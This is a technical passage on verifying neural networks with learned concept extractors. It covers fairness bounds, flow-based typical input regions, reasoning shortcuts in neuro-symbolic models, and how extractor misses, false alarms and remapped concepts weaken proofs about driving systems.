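A fairness property can define the group by any condition that a formula can express, not only by a column of the data. A ReLU extractor can be expressed this way. Morettin and colleagues say that certified networks can serve as predicates in the specification, and give a stop-sign detector as an example. They leave testing such specifications to future work.

Later research has supplied parts of this, but apparently not all of it. Manginas and colleagues computed bounds on the probability that a rule over extracted concepts holds, but they did this for robustness around single images, not for groups in a population. Boetius and colleagues made parity proofs much faster, but their groups are defined by columns in the data.

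Their method splits the input space into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, that the network approves everyone in it or rejects everyone in it, which avoids exact integration. In the credit-score example, suppose it has proved that the network rejects scores up to 0.4 and approves scores from 0.6, but has not yet proved either result for the scores in between. The approval rate is then between 16% and 36% in the group and between 64% and 84% outside it. The parity ratio is at most 36/64, or about 0.56, so the method can report a violation of the 0.8 threshold without examining the middle box further.

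To test the method's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data, where small networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The population model is a Bayesian network, which breaks the distribution into simpler dependencies. With up to seven input features the method finished in less than 30 minutes, but with eight it took more than an hour. With four features, network size had surprisingly little effect on running time, even up to 10,000 neurons, though the larger networks were no more accurate and may have computed equally simple functions.

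An extractor's extra neurons might be manageable, but the number of inputs would be a problem, because the inputs would be pixels and even a small colour photograph of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 input values. Exact integration scales even worse. In experiments with only three inputs and 96 hidden neurons, Morettin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on average for the least robust points in their hardest setting, even with their best heuristic.

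A proof is also less clearly worthwhile for parity than for robustness. Robustness depends on the worst case, which random testing can easily miss, whereas parity depends on averages, which testing estimates well. With 10,000 randomly chosen members of a group, the measured approval rate is usually within one percentage point of the true one. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty in high-risk applications. But if the population model was itself fitted to a sample, the bounds are certain only for that model, not for the real population. A proof is most useful for parity when a regulation or other agreement fixes the population model, or when the same network has to be checked against many possible populations.

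### VeriFlow and the set of typical inputs

A trained population model can also determine which inputs a property covers. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder to exclude meaningless images, but its threshold was a reconstruction distance, which does not indicate what share of real images pass. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) replaces the autoencoder with a density model whose threshold is defined in terms of probability.

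Their model is a *flow*, an invertible network F that turns random points z from a simple base distribution into points x = F(z) that resemble the training data. The density of an input x is

p(x) = p_base(F⁻¹(x)) × |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x|.

The second factor measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or shrinks space around x. In most flows it varies with x, but Abu Zaid and colleagues use only layers for which it is constant, so one input is more probable than another exactly when its latent point is more probable.

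The main building block is the additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, leaves one part unchanged, and adds a function of that part to the other:

y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁).

Subtracting m(y₁) from y₂ inverts the layer for any function m. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is *piecewise affine*, meaning it consists of finitely many linear pieces with constant shifts, so an SMT solver can handle it like any other ReLU network.

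For the base distribution, they choose one whose density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and falls as the sum grows. The most probable latent points with total probability q are then those with

|z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r,

where r depends on q. The absolute values are easy to express with linear constraints. F maps this region to the *upper density level set*, the set of the most probable inputs with total probability q.

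In two dimensions, take a base density proportional to e^(−|z₁|−|z₂|) and a flow with the single layer m(z₁) = ReLU(z₁). For q = 50%, r is about 1.68. The input (1, 1.5) has the latent point (1, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 1.5, so the input is typical. The input (1, −0.5) is closer to the origin than the first input, but its latent point is (1, −1.5), with a sum of 2.5, so it is not typical. A specification that begins with "for every typical input" needs only the inequality for r and the constraints for F.

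In a 2024 version of the paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues checked whether a small digit classifier is confident whenever it outputs a 7 or an 8, a property similar to P2 of Xie and colleagues. When they restricted the inputs to the most typical 1%, the solver's counterexamples looked like digits rather than noise. They note that autoencoders have a similar effect, so the advantage of a flow is control over q.

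The 2026 version includes a timing experiment that trains a flow on images of the digit 0 and checks a classifier with 91% accuracy for robustness around all typical zeros at once, rather than one image at a time. For pixel changes of up to 0.001, the combined proof took Marabou 3.7 seconds. Proving robustness separately for each image took longer in total once there were about 170 images with Marabou or about 160 with α-CROWN. For larger changes of 0.1, where the property was false, the break-even points were 23 and 7 images, respectively.

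These figures are optimistic because the solver behaved erratically when the query contained several networks. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that the proof covered only a small box inside the typical region, with less than 1% of the intended set. The 2024 experiments also showed that running time can grow quickly as the input region expands. Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN, a tool that propagates approximate sets through the layers, handled in 20 milliseconds. Although the paper names fairness as a motivation, its experiments concern digits and robustness, not groups of people.

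### Who counts as typical

Like the autoencoder, the flow is a trained part of the specification, so its errors affect which inputs a proof covers. A face-recognition property could easily involve three trained networks: the one being verified, an extractor that identifies the group, and a flow that models realistic photographs.

Abu Zaid and colleagues test their flows more carefully than Xie and colleagues tested their specification networks. They first compare real images' distances from the centre of the latent space with the distances expected under the base distribution. For the digit 0, the two cumulative distributions differed by at most 3.75 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The other digits gave similar results, though not all passed. They then test whether the images are spread in all directions as the base distribution requires, and the flows clearly failed.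 Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the typical region contains the real typical images very well but probably also contains some unrealistic ones.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion seems weaker than they suggest. Matching distances show that a region with q = 90% contains about 90% of real images, but not that these are the most typical 90%. Their recalibration, which adjusts r until the region contains the desired share of a test set, has the same limitation.

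Fairness depends heavily on which images a region leaves out. Only 4.3% of the training photographs in the study by Peychev and colleagues had the label "pale skin". A region that covers 95% of these photographs could omit every one with that label and still pass a check of its overall coverage. Even a perfect density model may rank members of a small group as atypical just because they are rare. An individual fairness proof restricted to typical inputs would then not cover the people it is meant to protect.

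A checking party could reduce this risk by training a separate flow for each group, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did for each digit, or by measuring coverage separately for each group. Both methods need photographs with reliable group labels. If those labels come from the supplier's extractor, the checking party will repeat the extractor's grouping errors when it measures coverage.

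## How an accurate model can learn the wrong concepts

A supplier may train its concept extractor without any concept labels. Marking the pedestrians in dashcam footage requires paid annotators, whereas a driving log already records when the driver braked. The supplier may therefore train a larger system that detects concepts and uses them to predict the driver's action, check that the predicted actions are right, and then ship only the part that detects concepts. But the larger system can get every action right with wrong concepts, and more or cleaner data of the same kind may not fix this.

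### Training on labels alone

A *neuro-symbolic predictor* consists of a concept extractor followed by a layer of rules. The extractor g turns an image into probabilities for concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". The rule layer derives a label from these concepts using rules the developer wrote in advance, called the *prior knowledge*. Marconato and colleagues use a simplified driving example in which the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. They consider being able to reuse the extractor elsewhere, for instance in verification, one of the main benefits of this design.

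Training usually compares only the final label with the correct answer. DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this type, calculates the probability of a label by weighted model counting. If the extractor treats the two concepts as independent, the driving rule gives

p(stop) = 1 − (1 − p(pedestrian)) × (1 − p(red light)).

Suppose the correct label for an image with a pedestrian and no traffic light is "stop". A good extractor might output 0.95 for a pedestrian and 0.02 for a red light, while one that confuses the two concepts might output 0.02 and 0.95. Both give "stop" a probability of 0.951, so they incur the same training penalty, and training does not favor the good extractor.

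Training can reinforce an early confusion. A small increase in p(red light) raises p(stop) at a rate of 1 − p(pedestrian), and a small increase in p(pedestrian) raises it at a rate of 1 − p(red light). If an image contains no red light but the extractor starts at 0.6 for a red light and 0.3 for a pedestrian, the rates are 0.7 for p(red light) and 0.4 for p(pedestrian). Training therefore pushes p(red light) up more strongly, even though it is already the higher of the two and should be low.

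A neuro-symbolic predictor can reach correct labels that obey the rules while using the wrong concepts, which Marconato and colleagues call a *reasoning shortcut*. The names in the rules make this easy to overlook. The word "pedestrian" only names one of the predictor's outputs, and training determines what that output detects, whereas in a logic program the programmer decides what the word means.

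### When labels cannot determine concepts

To state this precisely, let c be the true combination of concept values in an image, and β(c) the label that the rules assign to it. Suppose the extractor reports the same values for every image whose true combination is c, and call those values α(c). The function α is the *concept remapping*. For a perfect extractor it is the identity, α(c) = c. All training labels come out right exactly when

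β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c that occurs in the training data.

Any α other than the identity that meets this condition is a reasoning shortcut. An extractor may also be inconsistent, for example by confusing pedestrians with red lights only at night. In that case α(c) is an average of its outputs over all images with the combination c, and the shortcut is a mixture instead of a fixed substitution.

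If two different combinations c₁ and c₂ lead to the same label, the labels cannot determine the extractor. Marconato and colleagues prove this by changing a perfect extractor so that it outputs c₂ on images where it used to output c₁. The predicted labels stay the same, so the changed extractor fits the data exactly as well. The argument does not depend on the number of images, so it holds even with unlimited data, no labelling errors and entirely correct rules.

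Labels determine the concepts if every combination of concepts has its own label. With two yes/no concepts written as 0 and 1, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ produces four different labels, so a model that gets them all right must have the right concepts. Real tasks seldom come close to this. BDD-OIA, a set of annotated dashcam images often used to study shortcuts, has 21 yes/no concepts and four yes/no actions. That allows about two million combinations of concepts but at most 16 combinations of actions. Far more than 16 of the concept combinations occur on real roads, though many never do.

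### Twenty-seven ways to obey one driving rule

The driving rule is small enough to count every shortcut. There are four true combinations, and the extractor can report any of four combinations for each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. The condition on the labels restricts them as follows:

| What is in the image | Correct label | Reports that preserve the label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
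| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both |

This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that preserve every label. One is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut the extractor swaps the two concepts, and in another it reports both whenever either is present. In 15 of the shortcuts it misses the pedestrian in at least one situation. In one of those 15 it never reports a pedestrian, because it classifies every situation that requires stopping as a red light. A property about pedestrians would be vacuous for that extractor, even though the system it came from made no driving errors.

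The number of remappings that preserve every label grows very quickly, because M combinations that share a label contribute a factor of Mᴹ. If the extractor also has to report green lights, which this rule ignores, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", so there are 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 such remappings.

In this example, however, an accurate model must learn the intended concepts if the extractor computes each concept only from its own true counterpart, so that the "pedestrian" output depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. Each output then has four options: copy the truth, invert it, always report yes, or always report no. An image with neither concept must produce two noes, which rules out inverting and always reporting yes. An image with only a pedestrian must produce at least one yes. The red-light output is no for that image, so the pedestrian output must be yes, which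 means it copies the truth. The same reasoning applies to red lights, so only the intended pair remains out of the 16 possible pairs.

Marconato and colleagues call this kind of design *architectural disentanglement*. It works well for two handwritten digits, because the developer can cut the image in half and process each digit separately. A street scene can't be divided so simply, so someone has to draw a box around each object or trust another network to do so. A box labelled "pedestrian" is the kind of annotation the supplier was hoping to avoid.

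Whether processing each concept separately ensures that a model learns the right concepts also depends on the rule that links concepts to labels. If the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present, an extractor that inverts both concepts still gets every label right.

Even for the driving rule, gaps in the data can let the model learn the wrong concepts again. Suppose pedestrians appear in the footage only when the light is red. The data then contain no image of a pedestrian without a red light, so the extractor can report anything for such an image, and the number of remappings rises from 27 to 36. With separate processing, two remain, the intended one and one that detects red lights correctly but never reports a pedestrian.

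### The ambulance

Confusing two concepts can be harmless under one set of rules and dangerous under another. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights into an autonomous ambulance, which in an emergency may cross red lights and must stop only for pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the extractor detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. At a red light with nobody in the road, it detects a pedestrian, so the ambulance waits.

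Only four of the 27 remappings, those that are always right about pedestrians, give the right decision in every emergency. The other 23 had perfect scores on the original task but now fail in at least one situation. Training on both sets of rules from the beginning would reduce the 26 shortcuts to three. Those three are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the decision under either set of rules.

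In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tried the ambulance case on computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained each model on ordinary traffic rules, then tested it with the emergency exception. The F1 score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog, and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks, a system that applies the rules with fuzzy logic.

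It is hard to tell how much of this drop comes from confused concepts, because two models without any rule layer also dropped on the same test. An ordinary network lost the most of all (from 0.93 to 0.47), and a model that builds on CLIP lost the least (from 0.90 to 0.81). The direct scores for concepts are better evidence of confusion.

### Label scores and concept scores

The benchmark suite includes the true concepts for each image, so Bortolotti and colleagues could score labels and concepts separately. They used three tasks. In the first, the model adds two handwritten digits, but the training pairs are either both even or both odd. In another, it decides whether images of coloured shapes follow a common pattern. The last consists of the traffic scenes. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs:

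| Model | Digit sums: labels | Digit sums: concepts | Shapes: labels | Shapes: concepts | Traffic: labels | Traffic: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck, some concept labels | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
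| Network on CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

In the most striking result, DeepProbLog gets nearly all the digit sums right but has a concept score of 0.06, lower than the roughly 0.1 that guessing digits at random would give. It uses only about half of the ten digits. Since the rules of addition are built in, it must be reaching the right sums by adding the wrong numbers. For example, if the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, a model can read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 2 as a 4 and the 3 as a 1, and still get both sums right.

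The *concept bottleneck model* also predicts concepts first, but it learns a simple linear layer instead of using given rules. It had labels for only a few concepts, with 100 examples covering four of the ten digits and about 700 examples covering nine important traffic concepts, including pedestrians and red lights. These labels evidently helped, since its concepts scored higher than the other models' on all three tasks, but the scores were never much above 0.6.

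These results show that standard training often ends in a shortcut when one is available, and that the label score doesn't reveal it. They don't measure how common shortcuts are in commercial systems, because the team chose tasks that provably allow them. A low concept score can also reflect ordinary mistakes, especially in cluttered traffic scenes, where the labels are imperfect too. For the ordinary network and the CLIP model, the team had to extract the concepts from hidden layers with a separate technique, which adds noise.

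### When the model learns its rules as well

Everything so far assumes that the rules are fixed and correct, but many concept-based models learn them from data. For example, the classifier by Debot and colleagues selects rules from a learned list. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues extend the theory to such models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2026, first presented at NeurIPS 2025).

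With learned rules, the concepts have no names during training. Someone has to compare the outputs with labelled examples afterwards and decide which one means "pedestrian". It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that α is the identity. The paper asks instead whether a model has the *intended semantics*, which requires two things:

- Each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, possibly in a different order or with its values renamed (for example with yes and no exchanged).
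- The learned rules undo this reordering and renaming and then do what the true rules would do.

A model that fits the labels perfectly without meeting both requirements has a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The number of these shortcuts is the number of pairs of α and β that reproduce all the labels but don't have the intended semantics.

For the driving rule, suppose the learned rules assign "stop" to s of the four reported combinations. There are then (4 − s) × s³ suitable remappings, and there are 4, 6 and 4 such sets of rules for s = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 12 + 96 + 108 = 216 pairs of rules and remappings. Eight have the intended semantics, because there are two ways to order the concepts and two ways to name the values of each. The remaining 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rules are fixed. Swapping pedestrians and red lights no longer counts as a shortcut if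 the rules are swapped to match, because relabelling the outputs repairs it, but an extractor that gives the same report for both can't be repaired this way.

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained to classify whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can learn to output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and to subtract the second output from the first. This gives the correct labels for the three kinds of pair, 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination absent from the training data, it gives −1, which is not a valid label. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than the intended ones, and the experiments suggest that training tends to favour such simple solutions.

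### Conditions for recovering both parts

The main theorem gives conditions under which any model that fits the label distribution perfectly has the intended semantics. The image must determine the true concepts, and the true concepts must determine the label. The task must admit no joint shortcuts in which the extractor and the rules are fixed substitutions. The model's rule layer must also satisfy *extremality*, which means that if two concept combinations lead to different labels, splitting probability between them must make the model less confident in its answer than putting it all on whichever combination gives the more confident answer. Extremality ensures that ruling out fixed substitutions also rules out mixtures of them, so it is enough to count the fixed ones, which are finite in number. A version for fixed rules works the same way.

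Adding two digits satisfies the conditions when the model reads each digit separately and the data cover all the sums. In the experiments, most models did learn the right digits from sums alone. Predicting only whether the sum is odd does not satisfy them. The team matched each model's outputs to the true concepts as favourably as possible before scoring, and scored the learned rules by feeding them the true concepts. The table gives F1 scores:

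| Model | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts | Odd or even: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck, no concept labels | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
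| Ensemble of extractors | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The contrast between the two tasks is good evidence for the theory, because the images and the models are the same and only the labels differ. The task with only two possible answers for a hundred pairs of digits is an extreme case. The models arguably learned a correct but coarser concept, odd versus even, but that would be little help to a checking party that received an output named "7". On a third task, with rendered scenes of two to four objects, label scores were 0.99 and concept scores were at most 0.25, even for the model with the correct rules.

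### How far the remedies go

Bortolotti and colleagues then tried the usual remedies on the concept bottleneck. Three of these need no concept labels. *Reconstruction* requires that a second network can redraw the image from the concepts, which should stop the model from merging digits that look different. *Entropy maximisation* rewards the model for using all concept values about equally often. *Contrastive learning* pushes altered copies of one image towards the same concepts and different images towards different ones. None improved the concept or rule scores, even in combination, though contrastive learning made the model merge fewer concepts.

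Supervision worked better, but it had to cover both the concepts and the rules. The team trained the bottleneck on the three kinds of digit pair described above and tested it on the missing kind, an even digit followed by an odd one. Without extra supervision, its label score fell from 0.99 to 0.01, so it was systematically wrong rather than guessing. Showing it the correct label for each true concept combination, which teaches the rules directly, left the score at 0.01. Labels for all concepts raised it to 0.40, and both together raised it to 0.97. Even then, the rules scored only 0.69 on the new pairs when given the true concepts.

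The outlook is somewhat better when the rules are fixed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes models that classify an image by its similarity to labelled examples of each concept. One labelled image per concept was enough to counter shortcuts on digit sums and coloured shapes, and the method also helped on the BDD-OIA dashcam images. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues list this method, ordinary concept supervision and training on several tasks among the effective remedies for digit tasks. On BDD-OIA, however, none of the four strategies they list as tested, including concept supervision, removed all shortcuts.

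Concept labels may not cover every combination of concepts, since the number of combinations doubles with each added yes/no concept. A flexible extractor can fit all the labelled combinations and still be wrong about the rest. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) nevertheless calls concept labels the most reliable method, though a costly one.

### Shortcuts are possible, not inevitable

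Training doesn't pick remappings at random, so the count of 27 doesn't mean that a driving model has a 26 in 27 chance of learning the wrong concepts. Pedestrians and traffic lights look very different, so a network that has already learned from other data to tell them apart may well keep them apart. Marconato and colleagues expect pre-training on large collections of captioned images to help in this way, but they warn that such models still get some basic visual concepts wrong. They also say it is difficult to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

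Some tasks, such as adding digits that are read separately, rule out shortcuts. For these tasks, Marconato and colleagues review a guarantee that also covers imperfect models. As the label error shrinks, the concept error is at most on the order of the label error's k-th root, where k is the number of objects the model reads. With two digits, a label error of 1% can therefore coexist with a concept error on the order of 10%. Other tasks permit shortcuts because their rules have symmetries, which *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses to detect the shortcuts automatically.

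The theory also applies only to extractors trained on labels for something other than the concepts themselves. Xie and colleagues recommend training a separate network directly on the concept. That network has no rule layer that could turn a wrong concept into a right answer, so training penalizes it immediately if it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light.

The network can still be wrong for more familiar reasons. The annotations may contain errors, particularly if the supplier used a vision-language model to produce them to save money. The network may rely on a *spurious cue*, a feature that merely accompanies the concept in the training images. If most pedestrians in those images are on zebra crossings, it may learn to detect the stripes and then miss a pedestrian on a country road. It may also have learned the concept well for one city in summer but fail in another city in snow. The network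 could have either of these last two faults and still get a high concept score on the supplier's own test images if those images came from the same streets as the training data.

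## What a proof says when the concept is wrong

A solver takes the extractor's output as the definition of the concept, even when the extractor is wrong. The effect of a mistake on a proof therefore depends on which inputs the extractor gets wrong, not on whether the cause was a reasoning shortcut, a spurious cue or a lack of training data. Elementary logic and arithmetic are mostly enough to work out how much of the original requirement the proof still establishes.

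### The intended property and the proved property

Write C(x) for the true answer to the question of whether picture x shows a stop sign. The requirement on the car and the statement the solver checks are then:

- *Intended:* for every x, if C(x) = yes, then f(x) = brake.
- *Proved:* for every x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = brake.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their specification network "decides" the class of an image in place of the actual label.

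Suppose the solver has found a proof, and take any picture of a real stop sign at which the car fails to brake. If the extractor had reported the sign, the car would have braked, because the proof covers this picture too. So the extractor must have missed the sign. Every failure to brake at a real sign therefore lies among the extractor's misses:

{x : C(x) = yes and f(x) ≠ brake} ⊆ {x : C(x) = yes and g(x) = no}.

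Suppose stop signs appear in 2% of camera frames and the extractor misses 5% of those. Out of a million frames, 20,000 contain a sign, and the extractor misses 1,000 of them. The car fails to brake in at most those 1,000 frames, which are 0.1% of all frames and 5% of the frames with a sign. The property does not constrain the car when the extractor reports no sign, so the car may brake in all 1,000 frames or in none of them.

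A 5% limit on missed frames also doesn't determine how many signs the car misses entirely. A car approaching a junction sees the same sign in dozens of consecutive frames. If the extractor's misses are scattered, each sign goes undetected for only a moment. If they all fall on one sign in twenty, perhaps the ones behind branches, the car may drive straight past those signs.

The proof covers every possible input, so the relation between failures and misses holds everywhere, but the 5% figure applies only to the population of frames it was measured on. If the extractor misses 40% of signs in snow, the car may fail at up to 40% of them, and the proof is still correct.

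A proof that covers only typical inputs gives a weaker limit, because the car may also fail at any sign outside the typical region. If the region leaves out 10% of the frames with signs, the limit rises from 5% to 15%.

### Why the error rates do not multiply

Suppose that in tests the steering network fails to brake at 4% of signs and the extractor misses 5%. After a successful proof, every sign at which the steering network fails is also one that the extractor misses, so both fail together at 4% of signs. Multiplying the two rates would give only 0.2%, because it assumes that the two networks' errors are independent.

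Independent errors would make the proof impossible, because the extractor would detect 95% of the signs at which the steering network fails. Those signs make up 3.8% of all signs, and each would be a counterexample.

The proof shows that the car already brakes whenever the extractor reports a sign. Installing the extractor in the same car as a backup that triggers the brakes in those cases would therefore change nothing.

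The same reasoning explains why Xie and colleagues want the two networks to learn from different data. Two extractors could each miss 5% of signs but miss different ones. One, trained on the same pictures as the steering network, might miss every sign at which that network fails, so no real sign could prevent a proof. The other, trained on different pictures, might detect most of those signs, so the solver could return one of them as a counterexample.

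In the extreme case, the extractor is a copy of the steering network that reports a sign exactly when the network brakes. The proof that the car brakes whenever the extractor reports a sign then always succeeds, but the upper bound it gives on the car's failure rate is that failure rate itself.

### False alarms

Some requirements have the concept in the conclusion, for example "make an emergency stop only if there is an obstacle". The solver then proves that whenever f outputs an emergency stop, the extractor g reports an obstacle. An emergency stop on a clear road would violate the intended requirement, but after the proof this can happen only where g raises a false alarm. Obstacles that g misses can't lead to undetected violations, because the requirement always allows stopping for a real obstacle.

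If obstacles appear in 1% of frames and the extractor gives a false alarm in 0.5% of the others, the car makes unnecessary emergency stops in at most 0.495% of frames. Because real obstacles are also rare, up to a third of the frames in which the car makes an emergency stop could show a clear road, even if it stops in every frame with a real obstacle.

An extractor error that can't hide a violation can still produce a *spurious counterexample*, an image on which the car behaves correctly but the formal property fails. For the stop-sign property, this happens when the extractor reports a sign on an empty road and the car keeps driving.

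| Requirement | Error that can hide a violation | Error that can cause a spurious counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if there is a stop sign | Miss | False alarm |
| Make an emergency stop only if there is an obstacle | False alarm | Miss |
| In an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian | False alarm | Miss |

In the last row, negation reverses the roles because the condition requires the concept to be absent. If the extractor misses a pedestrian and the ambulance correctly waits, the solver returns that picture as a spurious counterexample. A developer who retrains the network to remove this apparent violation teaches the ambulance to drive at the pedestrian.

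If the network fails to brake at even one false alarm, that frame is a counterexample to the property, so a verified network must brake at all of them. Suppose 2% of frames contain a stop sign and the extractor gives a false alarm in 1% of the rest. Any network with the property then brakes unnecessarily in at least 0.98% of all frames. The extractor correctly reports a sign in only 1.9% of frames, so about a third of the braking the property requires is in frames without a sign.

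The supplier can reduce false alarms by raising the extractor's threshold. But this increases misses and makes the property easier to prove, as happened when the toy extractor's threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

Another option is to prove a weaker, probabilistic property. Morettin and colleagues allow requirements of the form "if the condition holds, the conclusion holds with probability at least k". With the false alarms above, only 1.9 of every 2.88 reported signs are real, so a perfectly behaved car would pass only if k were at most about 66%. But the formula doesn't specify which reported signs the car may ignore. A network could brake at all the false alarms and ignore just as many reported real signs. If it also ignored the signs the extractor misses, it could fail at up to 54% of all real signs and still meet the requirement.

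When a verified property uses several concepts, the intended property can fail only on inputs where the extractor gets at least one of them wrong. In the worst case, no two errors fall on the same input, so the error rates add up. For a property that uses all 21 concepts of the BDD-OIA dashcam images, a 2% error rate per concept could leave 42% of frames without a guarantee.

### Vacuous proofs

If the extractor misses every sign, the proof allows the car to fail at every sign. Engineers knew about such vacuous proofs long before they verified neural networks. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for AI agents, credits Beer and colleagues with a 2001 method for detecting them. According to a passage quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beer and colleagues found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of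 a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

A standard example of vacuous satisfaction is the rule that every request eventually receives a grant, which is true of any system that never sends a request. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chip designs, gives a general definition, under which a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it has no effect on whether it holds. A part has no effect if replacing it with "true" gives the same outcome as replacing it with "false".

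This test finds two kinds of vacuous proof for the stop-sign property:

- Replacing "f(x) = brake" with "true" gives a property that always holds. Replacing it with "false" gives "g(x) is never yes". The steering network therefore has no effect on the result exactly when the extractor never reports a sign.
- Replacing "g(x) = yes" with "false" gives a property that always holds. Replacing it with "true" gives "f(x) is always brake". The extractor therefore has no effect exactly when the car always brakes.

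A car that always brakes satisfies the intended property whatever the extractor gets wrong, but it is unusable. The dangerous case is an extractor that never reports a sign. The solver can rule this out by finding an input on which g outputs "yes". That query involves only the extractor, so it should usually be easier than the original one.

Finding such an input is weak evidence that the extractor detects real signs. In a chip, a reachable state with a request contains a real request, but a solver searching all possible pictures may find a patch of static that the extractor calls a stop sign, even if the extractor detects no real signs. The proof would then pass the formal test despite being vacuous in practice. If the proof covers only typical inputs, the search has to stay within the same region, because the proof is still vacuous if the extractor reports signs only outside it.

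Most vacuity will probably be partial. An extractor might recognise only large signs seen from the front in daylight, perhaps 30% of the signs a car encounters. A proof that uses that extractor could hold even if the car failed at the other 70%.

### Attacks that switch the concept off

Putting a sticker on a stop sign to keep cars from braking creates a new input, which a global proof also covers. If the car fails to brake, the extractor must have missed the sign too, so an attacker has to fool both the steering network and the extractor.

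How much protection this gives depends on how easily the extractor's output flips to "no", since the property then holds whatever the car does. The miss rate on ordinary pictures therefore understates the risk under attack, which depends on the share of signs for which some permitted change makes the extractor miss. An extractor that misses 5% of unaltered signs might miss 60% when an attacker chooses the change, and the car could then fail at up to 60% of signs.

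A stable extractor, however, makes the steering network's braking stable too. If the extractor classifies a photograph as containing a sign, and a verifier proves that no change of size up to ε alters this output, then the global property implies that the car brakes throughout the same neighbourhood, with no separate robustness proof for f. If the supplier can prove this stability for 80% of the sign photographs in a test set, the car is certain to brake for at least those 80% under any attack of size up to ε.

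### Remapped concepts

Misses and false alarms describe each concept separately. They are less useful for an extractor that systematically reports one concept as another, as reasoning shortcuts can cause it to do. The concept remapping α gives a more precise account. Write c(x) for the true combination of concepts in picture x, so that g(x) = α(c(x)), and φ for the specification. A solver that proves φ(g(x), f(x)) for every x has proved

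φ(α(c(x)), f(x)).

This is the original specification with the remapped concepts put in. For the driving example of Marconato and colleagues, the substitution gives these results:

| Extractor | "Stop if there is a pedestrian" | "In an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps pedestrians and red lights | Stop if there is a red light | In an emergency, go if there is no red light |
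| Reports only a red light when either is present | No requirement | In an emergency, always go |
| Reports both when either is present | Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light | In an emergency, go if there is neither |

With the swapped concepts, a proof that the car "stops for pedestrians" establishes that it stops at red lights. That is perhaps useful to know, but the car may ignore pedestrians completely. The result is worse for the ambulance rule, because a proof with the same extractor guarantees that in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when someone is in the road and there is no red light.

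A remapping can also make a property stronger than intended. If the extractor reports both "pedestrian" and "red light" whenever either is present, a proof that the car stops for "pedestrians" covers real pedestrians and red lights.

Of the 27 remappings that preserve every label under the driving rule, four leave the pedestrian property as intended. Eight strengthen it by adding red lights. The other 15 omit pedestrians in at least one situation, so the proof gives no assurance there.

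Verifying the rule used in training can't reveal any of this, because the result is the same with any of the 26 shortcut extractors as with a perfect one. For example, the rule's condition is "pedestrian or red light", which stays the same when the two concepts are swapped. All 26 shortcuts preserve every label, so they also preserve any property that depends on the concepts only through the label.

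For that one rule, the result is also correct, since the remapped statement is the intended one. Proving both "stop if there is a pedestrian" and "stop if there is a red light" works too, because together they are equivalent to the training rule. Either proof alone may be mislabelled or empty, but the two together still establish that the car stops in all the right situations. Results become unreliable for requirements that treat the concepts differently, such as the ambulance rule or a rule about keeping a certain distance from pedestrians.

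Even the training rule is safe only for combinations that occurred in the training data. For any other combination, the extractor may report neither concept, and the remapped rule would then not require the car to stop.

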